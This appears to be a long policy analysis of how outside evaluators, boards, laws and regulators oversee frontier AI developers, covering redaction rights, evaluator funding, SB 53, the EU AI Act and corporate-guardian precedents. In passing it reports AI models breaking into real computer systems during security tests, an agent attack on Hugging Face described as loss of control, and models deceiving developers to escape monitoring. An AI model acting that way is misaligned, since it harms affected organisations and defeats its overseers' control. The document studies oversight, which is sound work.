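Amodei said in September that evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon endorsed "editorial independence". But on 5 October, according to Reuters' sources, both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. By 8 October Anthropic had apparently become more flexible with some evaluators. Anthropic told Reuters that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

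Anthropic now sorts evaluators into three tiers. Those in the lowest, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need its approval to publish. Evaluators in the upper two can publish without approval and publicly challenge any redactions. Anthropic says a new evaluator first needs to learn how its models work and establish a working relationship. That is understandable, but it also lets the company decide which evaluators can publish criticism without its approval.

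Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's rules give the company time to fix problems before an evaluator publishes them. Security researchers often do the same for software companies, so that attackers do not learn about a flaw before a fix exists. This reason for delay is weaker when the finding is about bad management. Delay can also mean that a finding is published too late to influence a decision, such as whether to release a model.

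A more serious gap is that Transluce's agreement prevents it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce found that such a model was likely to attack other companies, it could not publish that finding before the model's release. But it could tell the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted report.

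An evaluator can keep its conclusions and still lose control of how they are presented. РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки*, also drawing on Reuters, reports that OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the report on the Hugging Face attack and removed non-public data. The researchers said the main conclusions had not changed, but most readers of a long report take in its emphasis better than its details.

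### What METR saw and the public did not

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

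METR's reviewers had read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples missing from the public version. Those examples led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so someone who relied on the public version would probably have trusted the monitoring too much. After METR published its review, the public could read this judgement but still could not see the examples behind it.

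Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it, because METR had agreed to do the work before the new terms existed. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. METR disclosed the veto right, but the public will usually hear about such a right only when the company does not use it to block publication.

The public and internal reports also differed in how they described AI's effect on the speed of Anthropic's own research. Anthropic told the public in August that the speedup was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the internal version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the internal figures that one indicator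 implied a speedup of 1.97. The public statement was accurate, but "about two" would have been more informative.

METR then published its own study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

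Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but wrote that the details were commercially sensitive. He added that publishing them might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

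This is a good argument, and it also favours keeping Anthropic's most valuable secrets. METR has not treated such redactions as suspicious in themselves. In 2025, it judged the redactions in an earlier Anthropic report justified on balance. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on a spring 2026 exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, found that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. The study of research speed dealt with a more sensitive subject, under older terms than those Anthropic announced in October. METR's reports under the newer terms will be a better test of whether the "narrow" categories are narrow in practice.

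Heavy redaction leaves the public with a conclusion it cannot check, so it has to rely much more on the evaluator's honesty.

### Is METR independent of Anthropic?

According to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, the Substack writer Kevin Bass alleged in September 2026 that METR has a conflict of interest because it ultimately depends on money from Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who invested in Anthropic. Protos did not check the claims.

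Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved a stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit in 2025. Forbes put it at no more than 0.8% of the company, which would have been worth over $7 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation. Moskovitz says the shares are entirely in the couple's foundation and bring them no personal benefit. Moskovitz and Tuna also fund Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. In 2022, Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, recommended about $1.5 million in grants to the Alignment Research Center, from which METR later split off. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, has written that the Anthropic shares did not go to Coefficient.

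METR says it takes no payment from Anthropic or any other AI company. In its policy, it also says that it has never been paid for an assessment that identifies a company, and that it "strives to be supported by broad and independent funders". It recently announced $71 million in new commitments over six months. It does accept free use of the companies' models (free tokens). This is a smaller form of dependence, but it matters more when evaluators need AI agents to read material they don't have time to read themselves.

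None of these ties lets Anthropic cut METR's budget, but a more plausible concern is that a donor with billions of dollars in Anthropic stock might prefer gentle reviews, and that METR's staff would know this without being told. Bebchuk and Hamdani raise a similar concern about directors who owe their seats to a controlling shareholder. METR's record is some evidence against the concern about its reviews. Weeks before Anthropic's stock market listing, METR publicly reported that the company's case for safety was inadequate and that its research was accelerating. A captured evaluator would probably have used softer words or published later. Nobody can compare these reviews with those an unconnected evaluator would have written, so the strength of the concern depends mainly on how much of METR's money comes from people with a stake in Anthropic, and whether METR could manage without it.

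Anthropic has a much more direct tie to another of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, which it pays. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

### What happens when an evaluator objects

No evaluator in these arrangements can stop a release. METR can publish a warning, but Anthropic's managers and directors decide how to respond. Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), but those examiners report to an authority that can punish the bank.

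OpenAI's arrangement is better in this respect, at least for Transluce, which can take disagreements about access or redactions to the SSC. The SSC can halt a release, so an unredacted warning to the committee could do more than a redacted one in the newspapers, if the committee is willing to act on it.

Outside review can also have an effect before the evaluator has found anything. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), by Anthropic, describes how the company searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude broke into real computer systems during security tests, and found three. While assembling transcripts to share with METR in August, Anthropic's staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. METR needed no power over Anthropic for this to happen, because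 the company only had to prepare the evidence for an outsider.

The companies can end these arrangements fairly easily. Anthropic and OpenAI both signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers pledged to work with independent evaluators, but the accord does not specify how reviews should work. Anthropic could stop working with METR, hire a less demanding evaluator and still claim to have kept the pledge. OpenAI's pilots expire automatically, Transluce's after six weeks and Apollo's after four months. OpenAI and Transluce intend to do a larger assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Until they do, Transluce is like a director on a one-year term, who has to think about reappointment when deciding how bluntly to criticise. Evaluators can also leave, but a developer that wanted less scrutiny might not object.

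### Standards that developers write themselves

Developers have also written most of the standards that evaluators use to judge them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), for example, links the dangers a model poses to the safeguards it needs. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the safeguards for each level of danger before its models reached the level below. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in 2025 that Anthropic had released a level-three model before fully defining the safeguards for level four. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the promise, and that its current policy defined the dangerous capabilities for level four. It had not published the detailed "warning sign evaluations" it once promised.

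Companies have good reasons to revise such policies. The early ones were guesses about technology that did not exist yet, and a bad rule can waste effort that would be more useful elsewhere. But a developer usually learns that a rule is burdensome at about the time the rule would start to constrain it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk had been low, but thought that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR could publish this disagreement, but Anthropic decides how to interpret its own threshold.

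California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives these policies some legal force. The largest developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it every year. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law lists subjects that a framework must cover, including catastrophic risks from models used internally, but it sets no maximum level of risk, so a developer can comply by following a weak framework. A company can also rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

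This gives a cautious lawyer a reason to promise less. OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the baseline requirements of SB 53 and other AI laws. Anthropic also has a "frontier compliance framework" separate from its RSP. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms appear in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says Anthropic's compliance framework is weaker than the RSP and has no binding provisions on internal use of models. He also objects that the RSP's third version dropped commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally. Amodei answered with a list of sacrifices Anthropic has made for safety, including supporting SB 53 and delaying its Mythos model.

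If the legally binding document is the weaker one, a company could break its more ambitious policy and still comply with its SB 53 framework. The law still forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and makes it harder to drop a commitment quietly.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also lets developers write their own frameworks and decide which risks are acceptable. Signing is voluntary, but it is the simplest way to show compliance with the AI Act, which is mandatory. Signatories have to send their frameworks and model reports to the EU's AI Office, so a regulator at least reads them and can object. In many cases they must also use external evaluators. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the code calls for "appropriate" access for evaluators without defining the term. A developer could argue that two days on site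 was appropriate, and an evaluator would have no definition to cite in reply.

### What regulators can do without permission

The European Commission has stronger powers under the AI Act itself, and it can use them without the developer's consent. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model directly or through experts of its choice, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

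These powers mostly concern models on the European market, so a developer could avoid much of their effect by keeping a model for internal use. The developer would lose sales, but the public would still be exposed to the kind of accident that happened at Hugging Face. The Commission also needs people who can understand what it receives. If it has to hire evaluators who hope to work for the developers later, the developers will regain some of their influence.

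In the United States, state attorneys general can demand evidence and go to court. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Rob Bonta's suit against OpenAI describes the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Bonta did not need OpenAI's agreement to sue, and the laws he relies on apply whatever OpenAI's own framework permits. But the suit came four months after the attack, and a judge will decide whether OpenAI must change anything. thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* criticises a draft federal bill from Anthropic, which would also leave the decision to block a model to a court.

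Regulators can act only on incidents they know about, and California's SB 53 defines the ones developers must report narrowly. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring counts only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke the deception and this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Agents that steal another company's code without hurting anyone may meet neither condition, and the developer is the first to judge whether they do.

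## Which safeguards have been proposed, and what would each prevent?

The easiest safeguard is probably for the company to publish the document that creates the hidden veto. This reveals the veto but doesn't remove it. The more ambitious proposals take power away from people, who will usually try to get around the new restrictions.

### Side agreements and expiry dates

Under a full disclosure rule, a developer would publish every agreement that gives anyone a say over its directors, its chief executive or its models. Stein-Perlman asked for something like this in 2024, when he requested the terms of Anthropic's trust. The rule should also cover agreements that favour safety, such as the unpublished contract that gives OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) its approval right. Companies could black out prices and security details.

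A company could evade the rule by leaving an agreement off the list, since outsiders wouldn't notice the omission of a contract they had never heard of. A stricter rule would make unpublished consent rights unenforceable, so investors would insist on publication to protect their own rights. Delaware law already does something similar for restrictions on selling shares. Such a restriction generally does not bind a buyer who didn't know about it unless the share certificate notes it conspicuously. The stricter rule still would not cover unwritten understandings, and it would not have applied to Microsoft's job offers in November 2023.

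A sunset clause ends a reserved power on a set date or after a set event. The Council of Institutional Investors asked SpaceX for a date within seven years of listing. Goosehead's founders instead kept their consent rights until their group owned less than 10% of the shares. Dates are harder to manipulate than ownership thresholds, because a group can sell most of its stock, stop at 10% and keep its rights. With either kind of clause, friendly directors can sign a new agreement just before the old one expires, unless renewal requires a vote of the other stockholders.

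A sunset clause also transfers power to someone else. When the special share held by Anthropic's founders ends, ordinary stockholders will elect the directors the founders used to elect, and those stockholders may care less about safety than the founders. An expiry date on a safety body's own powers could be worse, since the company might escape its oversight just by waiting for those powers to expire.

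### Directors whom the controller cannot choose alone

Bebchuk and Hamdani want a controlled company's public investors to have a say in some board seats. Several countries have tried versions of this.

| Country | What the other shareholders get | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | At least one seat at a listed company, for a candidate from the most popular minority list | The rest of the board can outvote that director |
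| Israel | A veto over at least two "external directors", and the power to re-elect them against the controller's wishes | A candidate for a first term normally needs the controller's support too |
| Britain (2014 rule) | A separate vote on independent directors | The controller can win a second vote after 90 days |

Israel's version looks the most useful for a board that may have to refuse the controller, because the other shareholders can reelect a director who has offended the controller. Italian law excludes minority lists with links to the majority's, but such links can be hard to prove, so a controller might arrange for a friend to submit the "minority" list.

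These rules protect investors from a controller, but investors have no particular reason to elect someone who will delay a profitable model. At Anthropic, a director elected by public stockholders might well press the trust's directors to release models faster. A rule meant to protect the public has to give the vote or veto to someone who represents the public. For example, California's attorney general could have the right to reject a new chair of OpenAI's SSC. That would make it harder for the Foundation's board to replace a stubborn chair with a compliant one. But it would also give an elected politician influence over a private board, and the next attorney general might use that influence differently.

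Fixed, non-renewable terms are meant to keep directors from voting in ways that help them get reappointed. Members of the European Central Bank's executive board, for example, serve eight years and cannot serve again. A director with such a term may still think about their next job, and the term offers little protection if someone can end it early.

A ban on sitting on both boards would stop the same people from approving a decision on one board and reviewing it on the other, as nine directors can at OpenAI. The overseeing board would know less about the company, but its members could attend company meetings without a vote, as Christiano does at OpenAI. A company could still comply by appointing the chief executive's friends, since the ban wouldn't cover personal loyalties.

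Filling vacancies automatically would remove the advantage of leaving a seat empty. International arbitration has done this for decades. Under the United Nations' model rules, if the two sides' arbitrators can't agree on a presiding arbitrator within 30 days, an outside authority appoints one. At Larch AI, the imaginary developer with a vacant seventh seat, a chief executive with a tie-breaking vote could hold out for a candidate who sided with the founders at least 90% of the time. If an outside authority were about to appoint someone who would side with the founders about half the time, holding out would gain them almost nothing.

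This safeguard fails if one side can dismiss the new appointee. In July 2025 the term of Alina Habba, New Jersey's interim chief federal prosecutor, was ending, and the state's federal judges used their legal power to name a successor. The Trump administration fired the successor the same day and kept Habba in charge under another title. Courts later ruled that she was serving unlawfully, and she resigned in December.

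### The overseer's own people and money

In the earlier example, which uses Aghion and Tirole's model, the board understood one proposal in five and approved 72% of management's choices without understanding them. If the board had enough staff to understand half of the proposals, that figure would fall to 45% without any change in its legal powers.

Since 2002, American law has let the audit committee of a listed company hire its own lawyers and advisers, and the company must pay what the committee decides is appropriate. A safety committee could have the same right. Meta went further by putting $130 million into a trust to fund its Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about posts on its platforms. A trust keeps the company from stopping payments during a dispute, but the money eventually runs out and the overseer has to ask for more.

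In November 2023, separate lawyers might also have helped OpenAI's directors work out what they could safely tell the staff, but the lawyers could not have matched Microsoft's job offer to those staff.

*Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (Schuett, 2024) proposes a team of employees who test whether the company's risk management works and report directly to the board. Managers run the safeguards, risk specialists advise the managers, and the auditors check both. Before the attack on Hugging Face, such a team could have noticed that OpenAI was not running its monitors on its cyber evaluations.

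Schuett also suggests that the auditors could receive reports from whistleblowers. He warns that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on auditors who can recognise a bad practice. Managers who set the auditors' pay or decide their promotions can influence them without interfering openly, so the board would have to control both pay and promotions. The New York Stock Exchange requires an internal audit function. Nasdaq, where Anthropic is listed, withdrew a similar proposal in 2013. Internal auditors mostly work on financial controls, so a company could meet such a requirement without auditing any AI models.

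Whistleblowing can get bad news to the board when managers withhold it. California's SB 53 requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel and, normally, to pass the reports to their directors every quarter. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* notes that the law also protects whistleblowers. But its main protections cover employees whose job is to manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who finds a problem may have to rely on weaker general laws.

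The threat of losing money can also keep people quiet. OpenAI used to ask departing employees to promise not to criticise it, and its documents said they could lose their vested shares if they refused. After Kelsey Piper reported this for Vox in May 2024, Altman said the company had never taken anyone's shares back, and it dropped the terms. A law can void such promises, but it can do little for people whose former colleagues shun them.

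In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that two-thirds of both houses of Congress might support federal protection for AI whistleblowers. That would be enough votes (67 senators and 290 representatives) to override a veto by President Trump, who opposes strong AI regulation.

### Standards for ethics boards and outside audits

*How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) sets out five choices a company makes about its board: its responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it decides and whether its decisions bind the company, and its resources. A company that had to disclose all five choices publicly could not easily announce an ethics board as vaguely defined as the one Google reportedly promised DeepMind.

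An advisory board can still have some influence. In 2022 the ethics board of Axon, which makes Taser weapons, voted eight to four against a small trial of armed drones. Weeks later the chief executive announced plans for Taser drones in schools. Nine board members resigned, and Axon paused the project. The resignations evidently put pressure on the company, but members can resign only once.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four "assurance levels" for outside audits. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest is continuous checking that should work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. Common levels would make it harder to present a few days on site as a thorough independent audit, but a developer could still buy the lowest level and advertise that it had passed. Some of the paper's contributors work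 at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would presumably get more work under such a system, but these contributors also bring experience of auditing.

Who chooses and pays the auditor may matter as much as the standard the auditor applies. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), a study in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. The auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true levels were usually higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

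The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the central payment achieved by itself. Measuring smoke is much easier than judging whether a model is misaligned. This probably makes the conflict of interest worse for AI, because an auditor who wants to please the client has more room to interpret the evidence generously. A common fund with random assignment would suit AI auditing if there were enough qualified auditors to assign.

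### A regulator that can say no

When Dario Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in September, he compared them to bank examiners. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking law expert who heads the University of Wyoming's law school, objected that bank examiners can order a bank to stop an activity or change its managers, while Amodei's evaluators could not do the same to an AI company. She thought that if the company also chose the evaluators and could ignore their conclusions, they would look like an internal compliance department. 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026) relays her comments from CNBC.

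Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, added the missing power in November. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out his outline of a law for frontier companies:

- Companies would assess risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or using it internally, and report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would test the models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
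- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A much more capable model could not help build its successors for an initial 60 to 90 days, except in safety work.
- A qualified agency would set capability thresholds that no model could pass without matching improvements in safety.

Such a law would close the main gaps in the voluntary arrangements. A developer could no longer end an evaluator's pilot because the pilot had become inconvenient, and the regulator would have authority over models the developer kept internal.

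The proposal would still leave room for evasion. The outline gives no figures for the thresholds, and a developer could improve its models in many small steps, none of them "much more capable" than the last, or describe ordinary research as safety work. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Mowshowitz (thezvi) supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that anyone can specify a report that a determined company could not game. Others think the whole plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

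A government could also abuse a power to block models, a risk Anthropic has reason to recognise after its dispute with the defence department. Anthropic's earlier framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, therefore pairs a blocking power with safeguards against misuse.

### Is it regulatory capture?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, calls the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. He argues that it imposes fixed costs "that big labs can absorb", according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reposts an Axios report. His economics are sound, since a $50 million compliance bill is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion but half of revenue for one that earns $100 million. Hill, who has no evident stake in the argument, also says that constant supervision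 tends to favour large banks over small ones.

Amodei's plan, as he describes it, would exempt smaller companies, including most start-ups. The burden would fall on a company about to reach the frontier, the kind of rival that Anthropic and OpenAI might most like to slow down. Exempting small developers also carries a risk, because people can download some of their models and remove the safeguards.

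Sacks had made a different argument in September, quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI are the frontier, so they can slow down without anyone's permission if their models frighten them. Anthropic has since delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. But a company can cancel its own delay, and it can't make its competitors slow down. Amodei argues for a law because a single company that refused to cooperate could endanger the public.

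Motives are hard to establish, and a self-interested proposal can still be a good one, so a bill's details are better evidence of capture. A law written for the incumbents' benefit would probably shield them from lawsuits and override stricter state laws. In his November outline, Amodei rejects the shield and mostly rejects overriding state laws, asking for a federal law that is "a floor rather than a ceiling". An earlier Anthropic draft bill, which leaked in the autumn, would have overridden so much state law that thezvi did not think it clearly better than passing nothing. The charge of capture therefore fits that draft better than the outline, which has not yet reached Congress as a bill.

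### AI systems that refuse

Some researchers propose training AI systems to refuse to help leaders get round a board or a regulator. For example, a system would decline to hide test results from a safety committee. Such refusals would replace some of the resistance a company loses as AI takes over its employees' work.

The people most likely to want such help also control the training. They could keep a version without the refusals, or divide the task into pieces that each look harmless. The system would also need to tell a legitimate check from an illegitimate one, which courts and professors find difficult. A model that got this wrong could obstruct a board properly dismissing its chief executive.

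### What happened at Ben & Jerry's

Nearly all of these safeguards make an overseer harder to resist or remove, which is a mistake if the overseer has bad judgement. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, examine "self-appointed mission guardians", people who choose their own successors and can override investors. Critics usually worry that such guardians will give in to commercial pressure. Fried and Reiter warn that they may instead do too much, and both harm investors and bring about the opposite of what they want. (Fried has been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected with one of the disputes.)

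Their main example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed that an independent board would protect the social mission and brand. Nine of the eleven directors chose their own successors, and only they could remove one another. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations. For two decades the two sides kept their disputes private. By the board's account, Unilever dropped a plan to close a Vermont factory in 2008 because the board objected.

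In July 2021 the board of Ben & Jerry's decided to stop sales in territory Israel has occupied since 1967, and the company announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Israeli law forbids a company to refuse customers because of where they live, so in practice leaving the territories meant leaving Israel. The chief executive added a promise to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board told NBC that the promise did not reflect its position.

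At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. The directors' attempt to end the sales led the licensee to sue, and in June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him permanent rights to the business in Israel and the territories, including the Hebrew trademarks.

Ben & Jerry's board sued Unilever twice, alleging, among other things, that Unilever had refused to pay the independent directors and had withheld money meant for charities. A separately funded overseer would not have had to fear this. In 2025 Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, saying its trustees had resisted basic oversight, and then spun off its ice cream business as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum introduced a nine-year term limit and applied it to sitting directors, which removed three of them, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal. The other independent directors resigned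 rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the parent company's two appointees. The former directors have asked a court to let them challenge the changes.

### Should investors be able to remove the guardians?

Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in the failed attempt to dismiss Altman at OpenAI. They conclude that investors are safer when a large supermajority of stockholders has the right to remove the guardians, as at Anthropic. They call this right a "kill switch".

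The guardians at Ben & Jerry's failed by their own standards, at least over Israel, because Unilever could give the licensee what they had tried to take from him. *Social Mission Impossible (2024)* concludes from the company's history that an unchecked parent can mistreat a subsidiary with a social mission. OpenAI's directors also had enough power to start a fight but not to win it. Both cases could therefore support stronger guardians as easily as weaker ones. They could also support giving guardians powers that they can use without risking the whole company, such as a right to delay a model.

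Fried and Reiter argue that the boycott lay outside the mission the board was supposed to protect, which concerned matters like sustainable farming and had to be nonpartisan. If so, a court could have stopped the board even if investors had no right to dismiss it.

The harm to investors is real but hard to measure. Unilever lost almost $10 billion, about 6%, of its market value in July 2021, but it also published disappointing results that week.

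Three companies are also a very small sample, and only two of them, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, had guardians whom investors could not remove. Both arrangements failed, but even if each had only a 30% chance of failing, both would fail in 9% of cases. The two companies had operated for a combined total of about 25 years before their crises, or one crisis every 12 or 13 years. At that rate, Anthropic had a 79% chance of getting through its trust's first three years without a crisis even if the kill switch made no difference, so the absence of a crisis so far is very weak evidence that the kill switch works.

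Fried and Reiter leave out Hershey and Novo Nordisk because the bodies that control those companies have missions that largely agree with investors' interests. This is a reasonable way to study conflict, but it selects the companies where conflict was most likely. Fried told Gioino that Anthropic's arrangement has not yet been tested, and Fried and Reiter do not claim to know whether guardians at OpenAI are good for society.

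A right to remove guardians is also a veto over what they do, and it is hidden unless the company publishes its terms. The right can stop a plan even if nobody exercises it. Fried expects guardians to back off when investors strongly dislike a plan, and he sees this as an advantage. Outsiders would see that the guardians didn't carry out the plan, but not that investors had influenced them.

Investors also have little reason to distinguish a foolish decision from an expensive good one. Suppose guardians delay a model, which costs stockholders $20 billion but prevents an accident that would have cost other people $200 billion. Stockholders who care only about their returns will want to remove the guardians, just as they would if the delay had prevented nothing. Fried and Reiter accept that the kill switch makes guardians less able to pursue their mission. At Anthropic, the founders' votes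 may now make the switch very hard for outside investors to use, which weakens both the protection it gives investors and the threat it poses to guardians.

Other designs could deal with reckless guardians while doing less harm to the mission. Israel's external directors generally serve out their terms unless they breach their duties or stop meeting the legal requirements. An AI developer could similarly let investors ask a court to remove a guardian who had acted outside the mission, and let the remaining guardians choose the replacement. Investors would then have a remedy against a board like Ben & Jerry's, if Fried and Reiter are right about its mission, but could not abolish a safety body because it had cost them money. However, courts are slow, and a judge would have very little to enforce in a mission as broad as benefiting humanity.

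## How can one detect a check that no longer constrains anyone?

Hollowing out happens when a formal check keeps its legal form but loses its ability to change decisions. It can happen without any announcement, and even insiders may not notice. Outsiders can look for it by reading public documents and counting votes. Someone with access to minutes and staff can learn much more. A rehearsal can show things that no document contains, but it needs the company's full cooperation.

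### Following a decision through the documents

Descriptions of governance usually go body by body, listing who sits on the board and what the trust may do. It works better to start from a decision, such as releasing a model, using it internally, dismissing the chief executive or changing the rules. For each one, the four questions asked about Pell Labs can become a procedure:

1. Write down who can propose it, who can block it, and what happens if nobody acts.
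2. For each blocker, write down who appoints, removes and pays them, and who can leave their seat empty.
3. For each rule that lets someone block, write down who can change it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every new name, until the path leaves the company (at a court, say) or returns to a name already on it.

If the person a check is supposed to restrain holds all authority over it, directly or indirectly, the formal rules alone show that the check is empty. Iran's check on its supreme leader comes close, since he indirectly controls who may run for the Assembly of Experts, which can dismiss him.

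Hungary shows why it is worth looking beyond the first person who can block a decision. Viktor Orbán lost power in 2026 after 16 years, and Péter Magyar became prime minister with a large majority. Hungary's president has to sign every law, as the legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele explains in *Prof. Scheppele’s Three Priorities for Hungary*, an interview by Gultasli. A reader of the constitution might overlook him because he is mostly a figurehead. He was a holdover from Orbán's time with three years left in office, and a legal change the year before had removed parliament's route to impeaching him. Any other attempt to remove him would end up at the Constitutional Court, which Orbán had packed, and only that court's judges could remove one of their colleagues.

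Magyar's government was preparing a constitutional amendment to remove the president anyway. Scheppele supports the amendment, while critics object that it breaks the legal procedure. The president signed Magyar's first amendment, which limits prime ministers to eight years in office, so he was not blocking everything.

If a document is missing, the reviewer can trace how a decision would be made under each plausible version of its terms. For example, it is unclear whether the founders' special share counts in votes to change Anthropic's trust, but the founders have a veto or nearly have one either way.

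Internal rulebooks are also worth reading because staff use them to learn whom to obey. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI had not updated its Preparedness Framework since April 2025, before the restructuring. The framework therefore didn't mention the power of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) to stop a model's deployment. An employee who followed the framework might not know about this power unless OpenAI had explained it elsewhere.

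The analysis can also go out of date even if no document changes. Erpenbach, in *Board Oversight of AI*, describes companies that approve an AI tool for summarising documents and later use it to rank or screen them. The approval is still on file, but it doesn't cover the new use. She suggests that boards treat major model updates and new uses as possible reasons to reopen an approval. Her article is about companies that use AI and offers no data, but the problem could easily arise at a developer. A board might keep its power over public releases while the riskier decisions come to involve models that the company uses only internally.

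### Rules that do harm only in combination

A reviewer who checks rules one at a time can approve all of them and still miss their combined effect. In her 2013 article *The rule of law and the Frankenstate: Why governance checklists do not work*, Scheppele calls Orbán's Hungary a "Frankenstate", stitched together from rules that each worked normally in some other country.

Her main example, in The Nation's *Hungary and the End of Politics* (2014), is Hungary's election law. Germany let the populations of its electoral districts differ by up to 25%. This did little harm because half the seats came from party lists and were allocated in a way that restored proportionality. Hungary copied the tolerance for unequal districts but combined it with British-style district contests and list rules that favoured the largest party. In 2014 Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 45% of the vote and two-thirds of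 the seats. The allied opposition would have needed at least 6% more votes than Fidesz to win even a bare majority.

Two-thirds was also the majority needed to amend the constitution, so the election law helped Fidesz keep its power over every other rule. Whenever someone criticised a rule, the government could name a respectable democracy that had the same one.

Official reviewers had trouble detecting such checks in Hungary. Scheppele's *Worst Practices and the Transnational Legal Order* recounts how the Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, examined the country's new constitution in 2011. The Commission objected that Fidesz had adopted the text in a rushed and one-sided way, but made only mild suggestions about its contents. Meanwhile, Fidesz was reorganising the courts, the election commission and the media council, often ending officials' terms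 early and giving its own appointees longer ones. Few of these changes broke an international standard.

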